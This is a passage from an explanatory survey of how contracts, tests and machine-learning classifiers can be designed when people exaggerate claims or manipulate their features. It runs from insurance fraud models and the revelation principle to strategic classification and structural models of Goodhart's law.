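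Suppose a bicycle insurance policy pays nothing for damage below $500, and pays the damage minus $100 from there upwards. A cyclist with $300 of damage can do another $200 of damage and collect $400, which leaves a loss of $100. If the insurer instead pays $200 for the original $300 of damage, the cyclist still loses $100 but has no reason to damage the bicycle further, and the insurer saves $200. The insurer can do the same for every loss between $100 and $500, which results in an ordinary policy with a $100 deductible. This policy costs the insurer less, so competition lowers the premium too.

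Lauzier shows that any contract with a deductible, a fixed percentage of coinsurance and an upper limit is safe from owners destroying their own property. The payment never rises by more than a dollar for each dollar of damage, and destroying property costs its owner at least that much. Full insurance is safe for the same reason. The farmer's insurer has a harder problem because false accounts cost only 25 cents per dollar. In Lauzier's setting, the possibility of arson still hurts policyholders if the insurer would otherwise have offered a contract whose payment jumps at some level of damage, perhaps because each claim has a fixed administrative cost. They then get less coverage than they would if they could promise not to destroy anything.

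The replacement argument doesn't need a constant cost per dollar. With payments, it also works under Perez-Richet and Skreta's assumption that one large falsification never costs more than two smaller ones covering the same distance. Yet in their best tests, compliant agents often falsify. The results differ because an insurer that pays the cyclist $200 instead of $400 keeps the other $200, while a regulator has no payment to reduce. To remove falsification in the same way, the regulator would have to approve compliant cars less often, so that their makers were no better off than when they falsified, and it would lose approvals that it wanted to make.

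### When some falsification is worth tolerating

The argument fails when a large lie costs more than several small ones. With a quadratic cost, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, any payment that rises smoothly with the claim leads to some exaggeration, and only paying everyone the same amount prevents it entirely. Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract may involve falsification, though not at the highest incomes.

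*Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) applies this approach to insurance fraud. In its model, the insurer pays more than the loss on small claims and less than the loss on large ones.

Suppose accidents cause losses of between $1,000 and $9,000, with an average of $5,000. The payment rises by β for each extra dollar claimed, and inflating a claim by z dollars costs the policyholder z²/4,000. Setting the marginal gain, β, equal to the marginal cost, z/2,000, gives z = 2,000β. The cost of this exaggeration is 1,000β² dollars per claim. Suppose also that the policyholder would give up $1,000 to remove all the uncertainty about the size of the loss, and that this burden is proportional to the variance that remains. The total cost of risk and exaggeration is then

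1,000(1 − β)² + 1,000β²

If the payment puts no weight on the claim (β = 0), there is no fraud, but the policyholder bears all the risk, which is a cost of $1,000. At β = 1, the policyholder bears no risk but spends $1,000 on inflating the claim. The best weight is β = 0.5, at which risk and exaggeration cost $250 each. Everyone then inflates their claim by $1,000, and the insurer breaks even if it pays $2,000 plus half of the claim.

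| True loss | Claim | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $5,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| $9,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |

In Crocker and Morgan's model, the insurer can overpay small losses only because it can see whether an accident happened. Otherwise people with no loss would claim the extra money.

The insurer lowers the weight on claims because policyholders pay for the exaggeration, and they would rather bear some risk than spend so much on inflating their claims. Accuracy doesn't require a lower weight here. All policyholders exaggerate by the same amount, so an evaluator who cared only about accuracy would keep a weight of 1 and subtract $1,000 from each claim to recover the true loss exactly. If policyholders differed in their ability to game the rule, accuracy would be a second reason to lower the weight.

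Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, extended the idea to liability insurance, where the claimant is someone the policyholder has injured. In their model, the insurer can't use audits to deter exaggeration, and its best strategy is to underpay systematically at the margin, so that an extra dollar of claimed loss raises the payment by less than a dollar. The prospect of litigation limits how much the insurer can underpay.

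In a working paper, Crocker and Tennyson study the model empirically using liability settlements. Underpayment alone would be weak evidence for the theory, because an insurer that simply bargained hard would also underpay large claims. Comparing types of injury is more informative. If insurers are trying to deter exaggeration, their payments should rise less steeply with the claimed loss for a sprained neck, which is hard to verify, than for a broken leg.

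Insurers who can audit but can't commit to doing so may follow nearly the opposite pattern. Boyer (2001) found that their best contract combines a deductible, a lump sum and coinsurance, and overpays high losses by an amount that shrinks as the loss grows. Overpayment can help because an insurer without commitment audits only when it expects to save money. If an audit costs $500 and a successful fraud costs the insurer $5,000, auditing is worthwhile once 10% of claims are fraudulent. If the fraud costs $10,000, auditing is worthwhile at 5%. A larger payment therefore makes the threat of an audit believable at a lower rate of fraud. Whether an insurer should be generous with small claims or large ones depends on whether it deters fraud through the payment schedule or through audits.

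### Falsification that lowers the price of private information

In the insurance example, the insurer accepts exaggeration as a side effect. *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995) shows that a principal, the party that offers the contract, can also gain from the falsification itself. An agent can often use private information to get extra pay, which economists call an information rent. This rent may be very large under a contract that prevents all falsification, and allowing some falsification can reduce it.

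A buyer needs one item from a supplier whose production cost is $10 or $12, with equal probability. Only the supplier knows which. Making the cost look z dollars higher than it is costs the supplier z²/4 dollars. If the buyer pays $12 to a supplier who shows a cost of $12, a supplier with a cost of $10 can spend $1 on falsification to show $12 too, and make a profit of $1. To keep this supplier honest, the buyer has to pay it $11 when it shows its true cost. The average payment is then $11.50.

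Now suppose the buyer pays $12.25 to a supplier who shows a cost of $13, and $10 to one who shows a cost of $10. The high-cost supplier has to exaggerate by $1, which costs 25 cents, and breaks even. The low-cost supplier would have to exaggerate by $3, which costs $2.25, and would also only break even, so it has no reason to lie and accepts $10. The average payment falls to about $11.13, even though the buyer in effect covers the 25 cents the high-cost supplier spends on exaggerating.

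This works because the exaggeration costs the high-cost supplier less than it would cost the low-cost supplier to match it. If each dollar of exaggeration cost the same, the extra dollar would burden both equally and the buyer would gain nothing. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang 2021) shows more generally that a principal can do without wasteful hurdles when agents' preferences over the product and over the hurdle are positively correlated, in a sense the paper defines. For example, if a shop's keenest customers also mind queuing the least, making people queue for a discount wouldn't stop those customers from taking it.

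### Rewards for effort

Employers and investors often tie pay to results to make people work harder. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, studied an entrepreneur who chooses how hard to work, sees the resulting profit, and can then inflate it with secret borrowing before the investor sees it. If the cost of inflating profit is linear, the best contract is always manipulation-proof, by the same replacement argument as for the bicycle. If the cost is convex, meaning each extra dollar of false profit costs more than the last, the best contract sometimes tolerates manipulation.

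Suppose profit is $4 million, $7 million or $10 million. Inflating the report by $3 million costs the entrepreneur $4 million, and inflating it by $6 million costs $12 million. The contract pays $9 million for a reported profit of $10 million and nothing otherwise. An entrepreneur with $7 million reports $10 million and ends up with $5 million after the cost of inflating. One with $4 million doesn't inflate the report, because the $12 million cost exceeds the $9 million payment.

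The investor could prevent this manipulation by paying $5 million for an honest report of a $7 million profit. But an entrepreneur with a profit of only $4 million would then report $7 million and come out $1 million ahead, so the contract would partly reward failure. A contract that rules out manipulation and pays nothing for the lowest profit can't offer a top reward above $8 million. A contract that tolerates manipulation can offer $9 million, which gives the entrepreneur a stronger reason to avoid the lowest profit. The cost to the investor is small if hard work makes a middling profit unlikely, because the entrepreneur cheats only when the profit is middling.

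Lauzier proves that if higher profits are increasingly strong evidence of effort, and a technical condition holds, then the best contract involves cheating for some convex cost of manipulation. Economists often assume this property because it simplifies the mathematics. Lauzier concludes that economists who assume it can't ignore manipulation.

Keith Crocker and Joel Slemrod reached a similar conclusion about executive pay in 2007. As Lauzier describes their model, small lies about earnings cost little, so only completely flat pay would prevent them, and flat pay gives executives no reason to work. Studies of real companies consistently find more manipulation of reported earnings where executives have stronger incentive pay. Some economists argue that this correlation reflects efficient contracts, but badly designed contracts would produce it too. The argument for tolerating some manipulation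 also leaves out investors who are not parties to the contract. They had no say in the executive's pay, but inflated earnings can mislead them.

### Why truthful rules may not be enough

Under the revelation principle, which fails for Perez-Richet and Skreta's tests, a designer can find the best rule by considering only rules under which people report truthfully. The argument for it is that if people with income w report w′ under some rule, the designer can replace that rule with one that asks for true income and treats w as the old rule treated w′. Nobody gains by lying under the new rule, because it already gives each person the result of their best lie under the old one.

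When lying is costly, the substitution removes the cost along with the lie, and that cost may have stopped somebody else from making the same report. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives an example with a buyer, Beth, and a seller, Pam. Pam has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten, but she can judge it only by its appearance, which Pam can improve with dyes and scents. It costs Pam 10 to make rotten produce look decent, 30 to make rotten produce look fresh, and 10 to make decent produce look fresh. Acceptance is worth 20 to her.

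If Beth accepts anything that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 on making rotten produce look decent and gain 10. Beth should therefore accept only produce that looks fresh. Pam then dyes decent produce, which is worth the cost of 10, but leaves rotten produce alone because making it look fresh would cost 30, which is too much. Beth gets every decision right, which is impossible under any rule that keeps Pam from dyeing produce at all.

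Beth could solve her problem by accepting decent-looking crates but charging Pam a fee of 10 for each. The fee would cancel Pam's whole gain from making rotten produce look decent. She would also gain nothing from making decent produce look fresh to avoid the fee, because the dye costs just as much. Whether truthful rules are sufficient therefore depends on the payments the designer can use as well as the cost of lying.

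In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a principal pays an agent for the accuracy of a report and also uses the report to decide whether to approve something. The agent inflates the report. A truthful rule could produce the same outcome, but the principal would have to charge the agent for approval. Without that fee, the agent is honest only if the report is not used, so a principal who wants the report to affect approval must accept inflation. Where a feasibility condition holds, the outcome is still as good as if the principal could charge the fee.

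Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, show that a broader version of the revelation principle, proved by Roger Myerson in 1982, still holds when lying is costly. They separate what the agent says from the evidence the agent submits. Talking has no cost, so the designer can ask agents to describe themselves truthfully. Submitting a score has a cost, and the designer recommends which score each agent should submit, which may be a falsified one. For example, Pam would tell Beth that the produce was decent, and Beth would ask her to dye it.

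This version doesn't specify what the designer should recommend. Kephart notes that finding a workable set of recommendations is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. The problem becomes easy once the designer knows which signal each type of agent should send. The published version of *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) gives conditions on the costs of lying under which the designer can consider only one such assignment, such as the truthful one, without losing anything.

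## Strategic classification in machine learning

Computer scientists came to this problem through spam. Early filters learned which words were typical of spam, and spammers responded by adding words common in legitimate email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which each change to a message lowers the spammer's payoff. Later researchers extended the approach to lending, hiring and college admissions. They usually study yes-or-no decisions based on many features and look for rules that a computer can learn from examples.

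### From spam filters to commitment

The ordinary filter in this game adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the easiest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them if delivery is worth the effort. Dalvi and colleagues designed a second filter to anticipate these changes. For each message, it calculates which spam messages a spammer would have changed into it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

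The test set for both filters had 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. Once simulated spammers could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481. The second filter missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

This second filter was a best response to the way spammers had manipulated the first one. When both sides kept adjusting, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers added words typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter began to treat those words as signs of spam. Spammers then stopped using them, and the filter soon went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail.

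In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model a spam filter whose designer commits first, since real spammers can test a filter before they write. The model also drops the common assumption that whatever hurts the filter helps the spammer. Spammers want to make money, so a filter designed for the worst possible attack may guard against messages that nobody would profit from sending.

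In the simplest version of the spam-filter model, senders want a low spam score, but moving a message lowers their utility by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. Every message's score then falls by the same amount, which grows with the square of the filter's weights. This matches the linear lending model when all borrowers have the same gaming ability. The best filter leaves a wider margin on the spam side of its boundary than on the legitimate side.

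Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on 400 older messages at a time, using up to 582,100 features, and tested them on later mail. Their most successful version did significantly better than a standard filter in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter designed for a game in which both sides move at once, it did better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. The test shows that filters designed with an opponent in mind stay accurate for longer. It provides little evidence about the value of commitment, because the later messages were real mail written by people who had never seen any of these filters.

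### The jury and the contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and standard model. In the model, a jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each possible set of features. A contestant then decides whether to change their features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the contestant and rejection −1, so a contestant who would otherwise be rejected will change their features to be accepted if the loss from doing so is less than 2. The jury wants its decisions to be correct for the contestant's original features.

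In their opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If the school used this in admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

In the simplest case, the decision depends on one feature. Suppose a lender rates applicants from 0 to 10, their natural ratings are evenly spread, and only those with a natural rating of at least 6 will repay. Everyone finds it equally hard to raise their rating, and acceptance is worth a rise of at most one unit. If the cutoff is 6, everyone with a natural rating of at least 5 passes, so the lender wrongly accepts those between 5 and 6, who make up 10% of all applicants. If the lender raises the cutoff to 7, only those with a natural rating of at least 6 pass, and every decision is correct.

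An applicant who scores 5.9 would need another 1.1 units to reach the cutoff of 7 and gives up, while one who scores 7.5 passes without doing anything. An applicant who scores 6.2 deserves the loan but has to pay to raise the score by 0.8. A quarter of the qualified applicants are in this position. Averaged over all qualified applicants, the cost equals that of raising a score by an eighth of a unit. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this average the social burden.

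The higher cutoff works like Perez-Richet and Skreta's pass mark above the legal limit. The lender's rule stays as sharp as before, whereas Frankel and Kartik's evaluator makes the rule less steep.

### Costs that make the problem easy

With many features, the jury has an enormous number of possible rules to choose from. Hardt and colleagues found that the choice becomes simple when the cost of manipulation is separable. This means that the cost of changing features x into x′ has the form

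c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

In the most natural case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives the price of having a particular set of features. Moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and moving to a cheaper set of features costs nothing.

Let s be the lowest price of any set of features that the jury accepts. A contestant can pass if s − c₁(x) is less than 2, so the rule affects who passes only through s. The jury can therefore accept every set of features with a price of s or more without changing who passes, which means it only has to choose the number s.

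The algorithm chooses the cutoff s using examples of people whose original features and true qualifications are known. For each possible s, it predicts that a person will pass if c₁(x) is greater than s − 2, and counts how many people would be misclassified. It then publishes the cutoff with the fewest errors. This cutoff is 2 cost units higher than it would be if nobody could manipulate their features, as in the lending example, where one unit of rating costs 2.

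The algorithm is nearly as accurate as any rule can be when people manipulate their data, but even the best rule may be inaccurate. Suppose a lender sees how much money applicants have in a current account and a savings account, and people who save more are more likely to repay. If applicants can move money between the accounts for free, they can easily change the split but not the total. No rule can then make use of the split, however well it predicted repayment before people manipulated it. This also explains why the algorithm is fast even when the true pattern of who is qualified is too complicated to learn quickly, which Hardt and colleagues call surprising. The jury can't use the details of that pattern that people can easily fake.

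The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of features or how they are distributed, whereas Ball's results on scoring assume a joint elliptical distribution. Hardt and colleagues' formula implies that about 400,000 examples are enough to be 95% sure of coming within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. That figure covers the worst case. Far fewer would usually be enough, because the algorithm chooses only one number.

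Contestants may also have several ways to manipulate, each with its own separable cost, and use the one with the lowest cost. The jury then sets a cutoff for each method and accepts only contestants who meet all of them. The algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of methods. Any cost function on a finite set of features can be written as the minimum of separable costs, but it may take so many of them that the algorithm becomes too slow to be useful.

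Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They simulated the spammers' responses and deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong values for how hard each feature was to change. It still did better than a standard classifier once there was even a small amount of gaming. The difficulty values themselves were rough guesses. The researchers sorted 15 features into three levels of difficulty and described the exact values as "rather arbitrary".

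### Costs that make the problem hard

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general manipulation costs, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard. This holds even if the decision-maker knows everyone's true qualifications, and even if the costs behave like ordinary distances.

In the proof, every change to a record has a cost of either 1.5, which people will accept to get in, or 2.5, which they won't. Qualified people can pass only if the jury accepts certain intermediate records, because accepting their own records would let in a huge group of unqualified people. But each intermediate record is also within reach of two smaller unqualified groups. The jury gains only if it can choose intermediate records that let in the same few groups each time. Deciding whether such a choice exists is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true.

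The result rules out fast algorithms whose error shrinks steadily as the population grows, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. It does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, 1% of the best accuracy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) responds to the difficulty by studying rules that are only locally optimal. Such rules may be much worse than the best rule, as in the earlier example of a college stuck with a negative weight on test scores.

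### Learning from one applicant at a time

Hardt and colleagues' algorithm needs examples of people's original features, but a lender already using a rule sees only what applicants choose to show. Researchers in online strategic classification study an evaluator that judges people one at a time and learns from its mistakes.

Papers on strategic classification often describe the possible changes with a manipulation graph. Each point on the graph is a possible record, and a line joins two records if an applicant can change one into the other. An applicant who would be rejected moves to a neighbouring record that the rule accepts, if there is one. Otherwise the applicant's record stays the same. The strategic loss is 1 if the resulting decision is wrong and 0 if it is right.

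For example, suppose an applicant's record can be low, middle or high, and applicants can raise it by one step. Those whose original record is middle or high are qualified. If the lender accepts middle and high records, low applicants move up to middle, and the lender loses money on each of them. If it accepts only high records, middle applicants move up to high, low applicants can't reach the cutoff, and the lender avoids the loss. A graph of the possible changes can also include ones that don't fit on a scale, such as closing a card or opening a bank account.

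The lender announces a rule, the applicant responds, and the lender sees the new record and later learns whether the applicant was qualified. The lender often can't tell how the same applicant would have responded to another rule, because it doesn't know the original record. But applicants change their records only to pass, so a rejected applicant must be showing their original record. So must an accepted applicant if the rule also accepts every neighbouring record. A lender can therefore see an applicant's original record by accepting everyone for one round, at the risk of accepting somebody unqualified.

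Most research on these graphs has considered lenders that never randomise. Their unavoidable mistakes can grow in proportion to d × Δ, where d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes such a lender might have to make if nobody manipulated, and Δ is the largest number of changes open to any applicant. In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024) replaced this product with a single measure that gives the lowest achievable number of mistakes for any set of rules and graph.

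In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) asked whether a lender can do better by choosing its rule at random. The lender draws a rule and shows it to the applicant, who then responds.

Suppose first that one of n candidate rules would make no mistakes. In each round, the lender uses a rule that accepts everyone with a small probability p, and otherwise picks at random one of the candidate rules it has not yet eliminated. If only a few of the remaining rules would misclassify the applicant, a random pick is unlikely to cause a mistake. If many would misclassify the applicant, a round of accepting everyone eliminates all of those rules. With a well-chosen p, the lender's expected number of mistakes over T applicants is at most about 2√(T log n).

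With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, the lender would accept everyone about 2.6% of the time and expect at most about 520 mistakes. A lender that used each rule until it failed could make 999 mistakes. But with a million applicants, the limit for the randomised method rises to about 5,200 expected mistakes, so the simpler method has the better guarantee.

Hutton and colleagues proved that no method could remove this disadvantage over long periods. In their hardest case, each candidate rule accepts a single record, and an unqualified applicant can reach all but one of them. The lender has to find the one rule that this applicant can't satisfy, and each wrong guess rules out only one candidate. If the lender tries to learn faster by accepting more records, other applicants cause it to make more mistakes. Once T exceeds d × Δ², randomising can't bring the number of mistakes below about d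 × Δ, the limit that already applied to lenders who don't randomise.

The result is more favourable when no candidate rule is perfect. Researchers then measure regret, which is how many more mistakes the lender makes than the best single rule would have made, given how applicants would have responded to that rule. Hutton and colleagues reduced the growth of regret over T applicants from roughly T^(3/4) to √T, so 16 times as many applicants would lead to 4 times as much regret instead of 8 times. Their method learns from ordinary rejections as well as from rounds in which the lender accepts everyone.

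Regret grows at this rate even when nobody manipulates, so manipulation no longer slows learning in this sense. It can still do a lot of harm, because even the best single rule may make many mistakes when people respond to it.

The method works only if the lender reveals the rule it has drawn. If applicants know only the probabilities, regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* also found that hiding the current rule can increase mistakes.

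Hutton and colleagues also assume that the lender eventually learns whether each applicant was qualified. Real lenders don't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, study a lender that learns the outcome only for the people it accepts, but they assume that a linear rule determines who is qualified.

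### When people don't respond as predicted

These methods need detailed information about how people manipulate their features, but little about how those features are distributed. Hutton and colleagues assume that the lender knows the whole graph. They cite an earlier proof that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules. *Oneshot strategic classification under unknown costs* (2024) observes that most research in the field assumes the evaluator knows exactly how people would respond to any rule, usually because it knows their costs.

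Many models also assume that everyone faces the same manipulation costs. In the lending example, the cutoff of 7 was perfect because every applicant could raise their rating by one unit. Suppose instead that some applicants, spread evenly across the ratings, never manipulate. A cutoff of 6 wrongly accepts the people between 5 and 6 who manipulate, and a cutoff of 7 wrongly rejects the people between 6 and 7 who don't. The higher cutoff is therefore better only if more than half of applicants manipulate. If exactly half do, any cutoff from 6 to 7 gets 5% of decisions wrong, and raising it within that range only replaces wrongful acceptances with wrongful rejections. As in the linear model, differences in gaming ability cause errors that the evaluator can't subtract.

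If the lender can see which group each applicant belongs to, it can allow for differences between groups. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the method for separable costs to groups with different cost functions, provided the costs meet an extra condition. This doesn't help with differences the lender can't observe.

People may also fail to manipulate their data when it would benefit them, or manipulate it when it wouldn't. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants using prospect theory, a psychological theory of risky choice. The applicants dislike losses more than they value equal gains, have only a rough idea of where they stand, and misjudge probabilities. In one setting of the model, an applicant treats a 5% chance of acceptance as about 13%, and an 80% chance as about 60%.

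Lv and colleagues identify two ways in which a rule designed for rational applicants can fail. Over-defence occurs when the evaluator guards against manipulation that doesn't happen, as when a lender sets a cutoff of 7 and rejects an honest applicant at 6.5. Under-defence occurs when people manipulate more than expected. If fear of rejection leads some applicants at 5.5 to inflate their scores by 1.5 units, they also pass the cutoff of 7.

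They trained one classifier to expect rational applicants and another to expect biased ones, and compared them on six datasets. These are the percentages of correct decisions on two of the datasets, Adult and Credit. In the mixed population, 20% of applicants were rational.

| Classifier designed for | Actual applicants | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational applicants | Rational | 78.5 | 76.1 |
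| Rational applicants | Biased | 72.4 | 69.5 |
| Rational applicants | Mixed | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Biased applicants | Rational | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| Biased applicants | Biased | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Biased applicants | Mixed | 78.7 | 79.1 |

Designing for biased applicants lowered performance on the Adult data by about 3 percentage points when applicants were in fact rational, and raised it by 9 when they were biased. Lv and colleagues simulated the applicants' behaviour using the same psychological theory that they had built into their classifier. Their results show how much a wrong model of behaviour can reduce performance, but they don't establish that real borrowers behave this way.

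The direction of the mistake matters as much as its size, because over-defence calls for a lower cutoff and under-defence for a higher one. Lv and colleagues propose estimating people's biases from records of the same people before and after they manipulate their data. A lender that sees only the manipulated records would need another way to tell which correction to make.

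## Structural models of Goodhart's law

A lender with unmanipulated data on past borrowers can predict how future borrowers will manipulate theirs, provided it knows what manipulation costs them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist who formulated the law, shows how to build this prediction into a regression. The model is structural, meaning it uses people's aims and costs to derive how their behaviour changes with the rule, as Lucas had recommended.

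The evaluator knows the true features and outcomes of an earlier group of people, who had no reason to manipulate anything. It uses these data to choose a linear rule, which it announces to a later group. True features predict outcomes in the same way in both groups. People in the later group want a high prediction and can change their features at a cost, but the changes don't affect their outcomes.

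### Goodhart bias

Suppose the rule gives two features the weights β₁ and β₂, and shifting either feature by an amount a costs ca²/2. A person who shifts the first feature by a gains β₁a, so the best shift is β₁/c. The best shift for the second feature is β₂/c. The prediction for somebody with true features x₁ and x₂ is then

β₀ + β₁(x₁ + β₁/c) + β₂(x₂ + β₂/c) = (β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂) + (β₁² + β₂²)/c

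The first bracket on the right is the prediction the evaluator meant to make. Hennessy and Goodhart call the last term Goodhart bias. Each weight is squared because it determines both how far people move the feature and how much each unit of movement changes the prediction. The bias is positive even when a weight is negative, because people then lower the feature. With weights of 2 and 1 and c = 5, people shift the features by 0.4 and 0.2, and every prediction is too high by 1.

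The same sum of squares appears in Ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. Ridge chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λ(β₁² + β₂²), where λ sets the penalty's strength. This is the same as minimising the squared errors while capping the sum of squared weights at some value t. If the weights reach the cap, Goodhart bias is t/c, so a lower cap reduces it.

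Lasso, another common method, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, |β₁| + |β₂|, which corresponds to a different manipulation cost. Suppose the cost of shifting a feature by an amount a is |a|^p/p, so that p = 2 is the quadratic case with c = 1. The best shift then has size |β|^(1/(p−1)). A weight of 0.25 leads to a shift of 0.25 when p is 2, but 0.87 when p is 11. As p rises further, the cost of shifts smaller than one unit approaches zero, and the cost of larger shifts grows without bound. Everyone then moves each feature with a nonzero weight by about one unit, however small the weight, and the bias approaches |β₁| + |β₂|. Lasso often sets weights to exactly zero, and in this limit only a zero weight stops people from manipulating a feature.

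### Correcting the constant

These penalties reduce the bias, but the evaluator can remove it completely. As in signal-jamming, everyone distorts their data by the same amount, so the evaluator can keep the original weights and subtract the bias from the constant.

Shrinking the weights helps more when the constant has to stay where it is. Suppose there is one feature, its variance, its clean weight and c are all 1, and the clean rule is right on average. Apart from unpredictable noise, the expected squared error is

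(1 − β)² + β⁴

This is the same curve as in the earlier flattening example, so the best weight is again about 0.59. Here, however, the β⁴ term comes from a bias that everyone shares, so an evaluator who could lower the constant by 1 would keep the full weight and have no error beyond the noise.

*Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluators who can make only limited changes to an existing formula. Its main case is Medicare Advantage, in which the American government pays private insurers more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. Insurers respond by recording more diagnoses, at a projected cost of $40 billion in 2025. Officials have dropped some diagnoses, including angina, from the formula and restricted the weights on others.

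If the constant stays at its clean value, the best weights in this model come from a version of Ridge that penalises a feature more heavily the easier it is to manipulate. Ordinary Ridge does equally well if all features are equally easy to manipulate. Kaur and colleagues conclude that officials shouldn't drop a diagnosis just because insurers can easily add it. A predictive diagnosis may be worth keeping with a lower weight, unless a harder-to-manipulate one carries much of the same information.

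### Costs that depend on percentages

In financial statements, the cost of an exaggeration may depend on its size relative to the true figure. Hennessy and Goodhart model this with a cost of

(c/2)(a/x)²x

Inflating revenue by 10% then costs a firm twice as much if its true revenue is twice as high. The best shift is (β/c)x, so everyone inflates the feature by the same percentage. The bias from that feature is β²x/c, which is larger for people with higher true values, so lowering the constant can't remove it. Neither the Ridge nor the Lasso penalty matches this bias, because both depend only on the weights.

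The evaluator has to change the weight itself. If β is the clean weight, the new weight β̃ must satisfy

β̃ + β̃²/c = β

With c = 2, a clean weight of 0.375 falls to about 0.32. A clean weight of −0.375 has to become −0.5, because people then hide a quarter of the feature, and −0.5 times the remaining three-quarters is −0.375. Ridge and Lasso pull weights towards zero, so they would move the negative weight in the wrong direction.

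Sometimes no weight works. If the clean weight in this example were below −0.5, a harsher rule would lead people to hide so much more that the effective weight could never reach the clean one.

### Testing each rule on the data it would produce

Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general algorithm that doesn't require a separate formula for each kind of cost. For each candidate set of weights, the evaluator calculates how the people in the clean data would have manipulated their features if they had faced those weights, then measures how well the weights predict these people's known outcomes from the altered features. The evaluator chooses the candidate that minimizes the sum of the prediction error and any penalty on the weights.

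Suppose a lender rates small firms by their number of customer references, x₁, and their revenue in units of $100,000, x₂. In the clean data, the correct rating is exactly 20 + 2x₁ + 3x₂. Faking references has the quadratic cost that depends on the absolute shift, inflating revenue has the cost that depends on percentages, and c is 4 for both. Firm A has 4 references and revenue of 2, Firm B has 2 and 6, and Firm C has 6 and 4. Their correct ratings are 34, 42 and 44.

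If the lender announces the clean rule, each firm adds half a reference on average and inflates its revenue by 75%. Firm A reports 4.5 references and revenue of 3.5, so its rating is 39.5 instead of 34. The table shows the errors under four candidate rules.

| Constant | Weight on references | Weight on revenue | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
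| 20 | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 10 | 113.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 19 | 2 | 1.71 | −1.1 | −3.3 | −2.2 | 5.7 |
| 19 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the constant to 10 makes the ratings right on average but still favours firms with high revenue. The lender would get the rule with a weight of 1.71 by refitting the clean rule once to the manipulated data. This rule overcorrects, because firms inflate their revenue less when the weight is lower. The last rule gets every rating right. The constant falls by 1 to offset the fake references, and the lower weight on revenue offsets the 50% by which firms inflate it under this rule.

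Refitting the last rule to the data it produces would leave it unchanged, so this commitment rule is also a fixed-point rule. The two coincide because manipulation causes no information loss here, so the lender gains nothing by accepting misallocation. Gamba and Hennesy also found the two rules numerically similar in their credit-scoring model when manipulation costs were quadratic.

In their calculations with quadratic costs, however, refitting raised the weight above its clean value and lowered the constant. This happened because borrowers with better true records manipulate less in that model, which makes borrowers' figures more alike. An evaluator therefore needs to know how manipulation varies with the true feature to tell whether to raise or lower the weight.

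Like the managers in Holmström's model, firms have to keep manipulating under the corrected rule. Firm B spends the equivalent of 3.5 rating points on it. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted it would choose a stronger Ridge penalty when all costs are quadratic and equal. Averaging two models can also reduce the waste. If each model gives a weight of 1 to a different feature, their average gives each feature a weight of ½, and people spend half as much on manipulation.

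### Why Goodhart bias is different from overfitting

Statisticians normally use Ridge and Lasso to prevent overfitting, which is fitting a model to chance patterns in a limited sample. The best penalty for that purpose gets smaller as the sample grows, but Goodhart bias remains however much clean data the evaluator has.

Cross-validation, the usual test for overfitting, also misses this problem. A statistician fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Nobody manipulated either part, so the model can pass the test and still fail once people respond to it. Hennessy and Goodhart therefore alter the training data before evaluating a rule on them.

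### When people's costs differ

The corrections are exact only if everyone faces the same known costs. If the true value of c in the lending example were 2 instead of 4, the last rule would overrate the three firms by 3, 7 and 5 points. Researchers have tried to measure such costs in a field experiment in Kenya, using a similar estimator.

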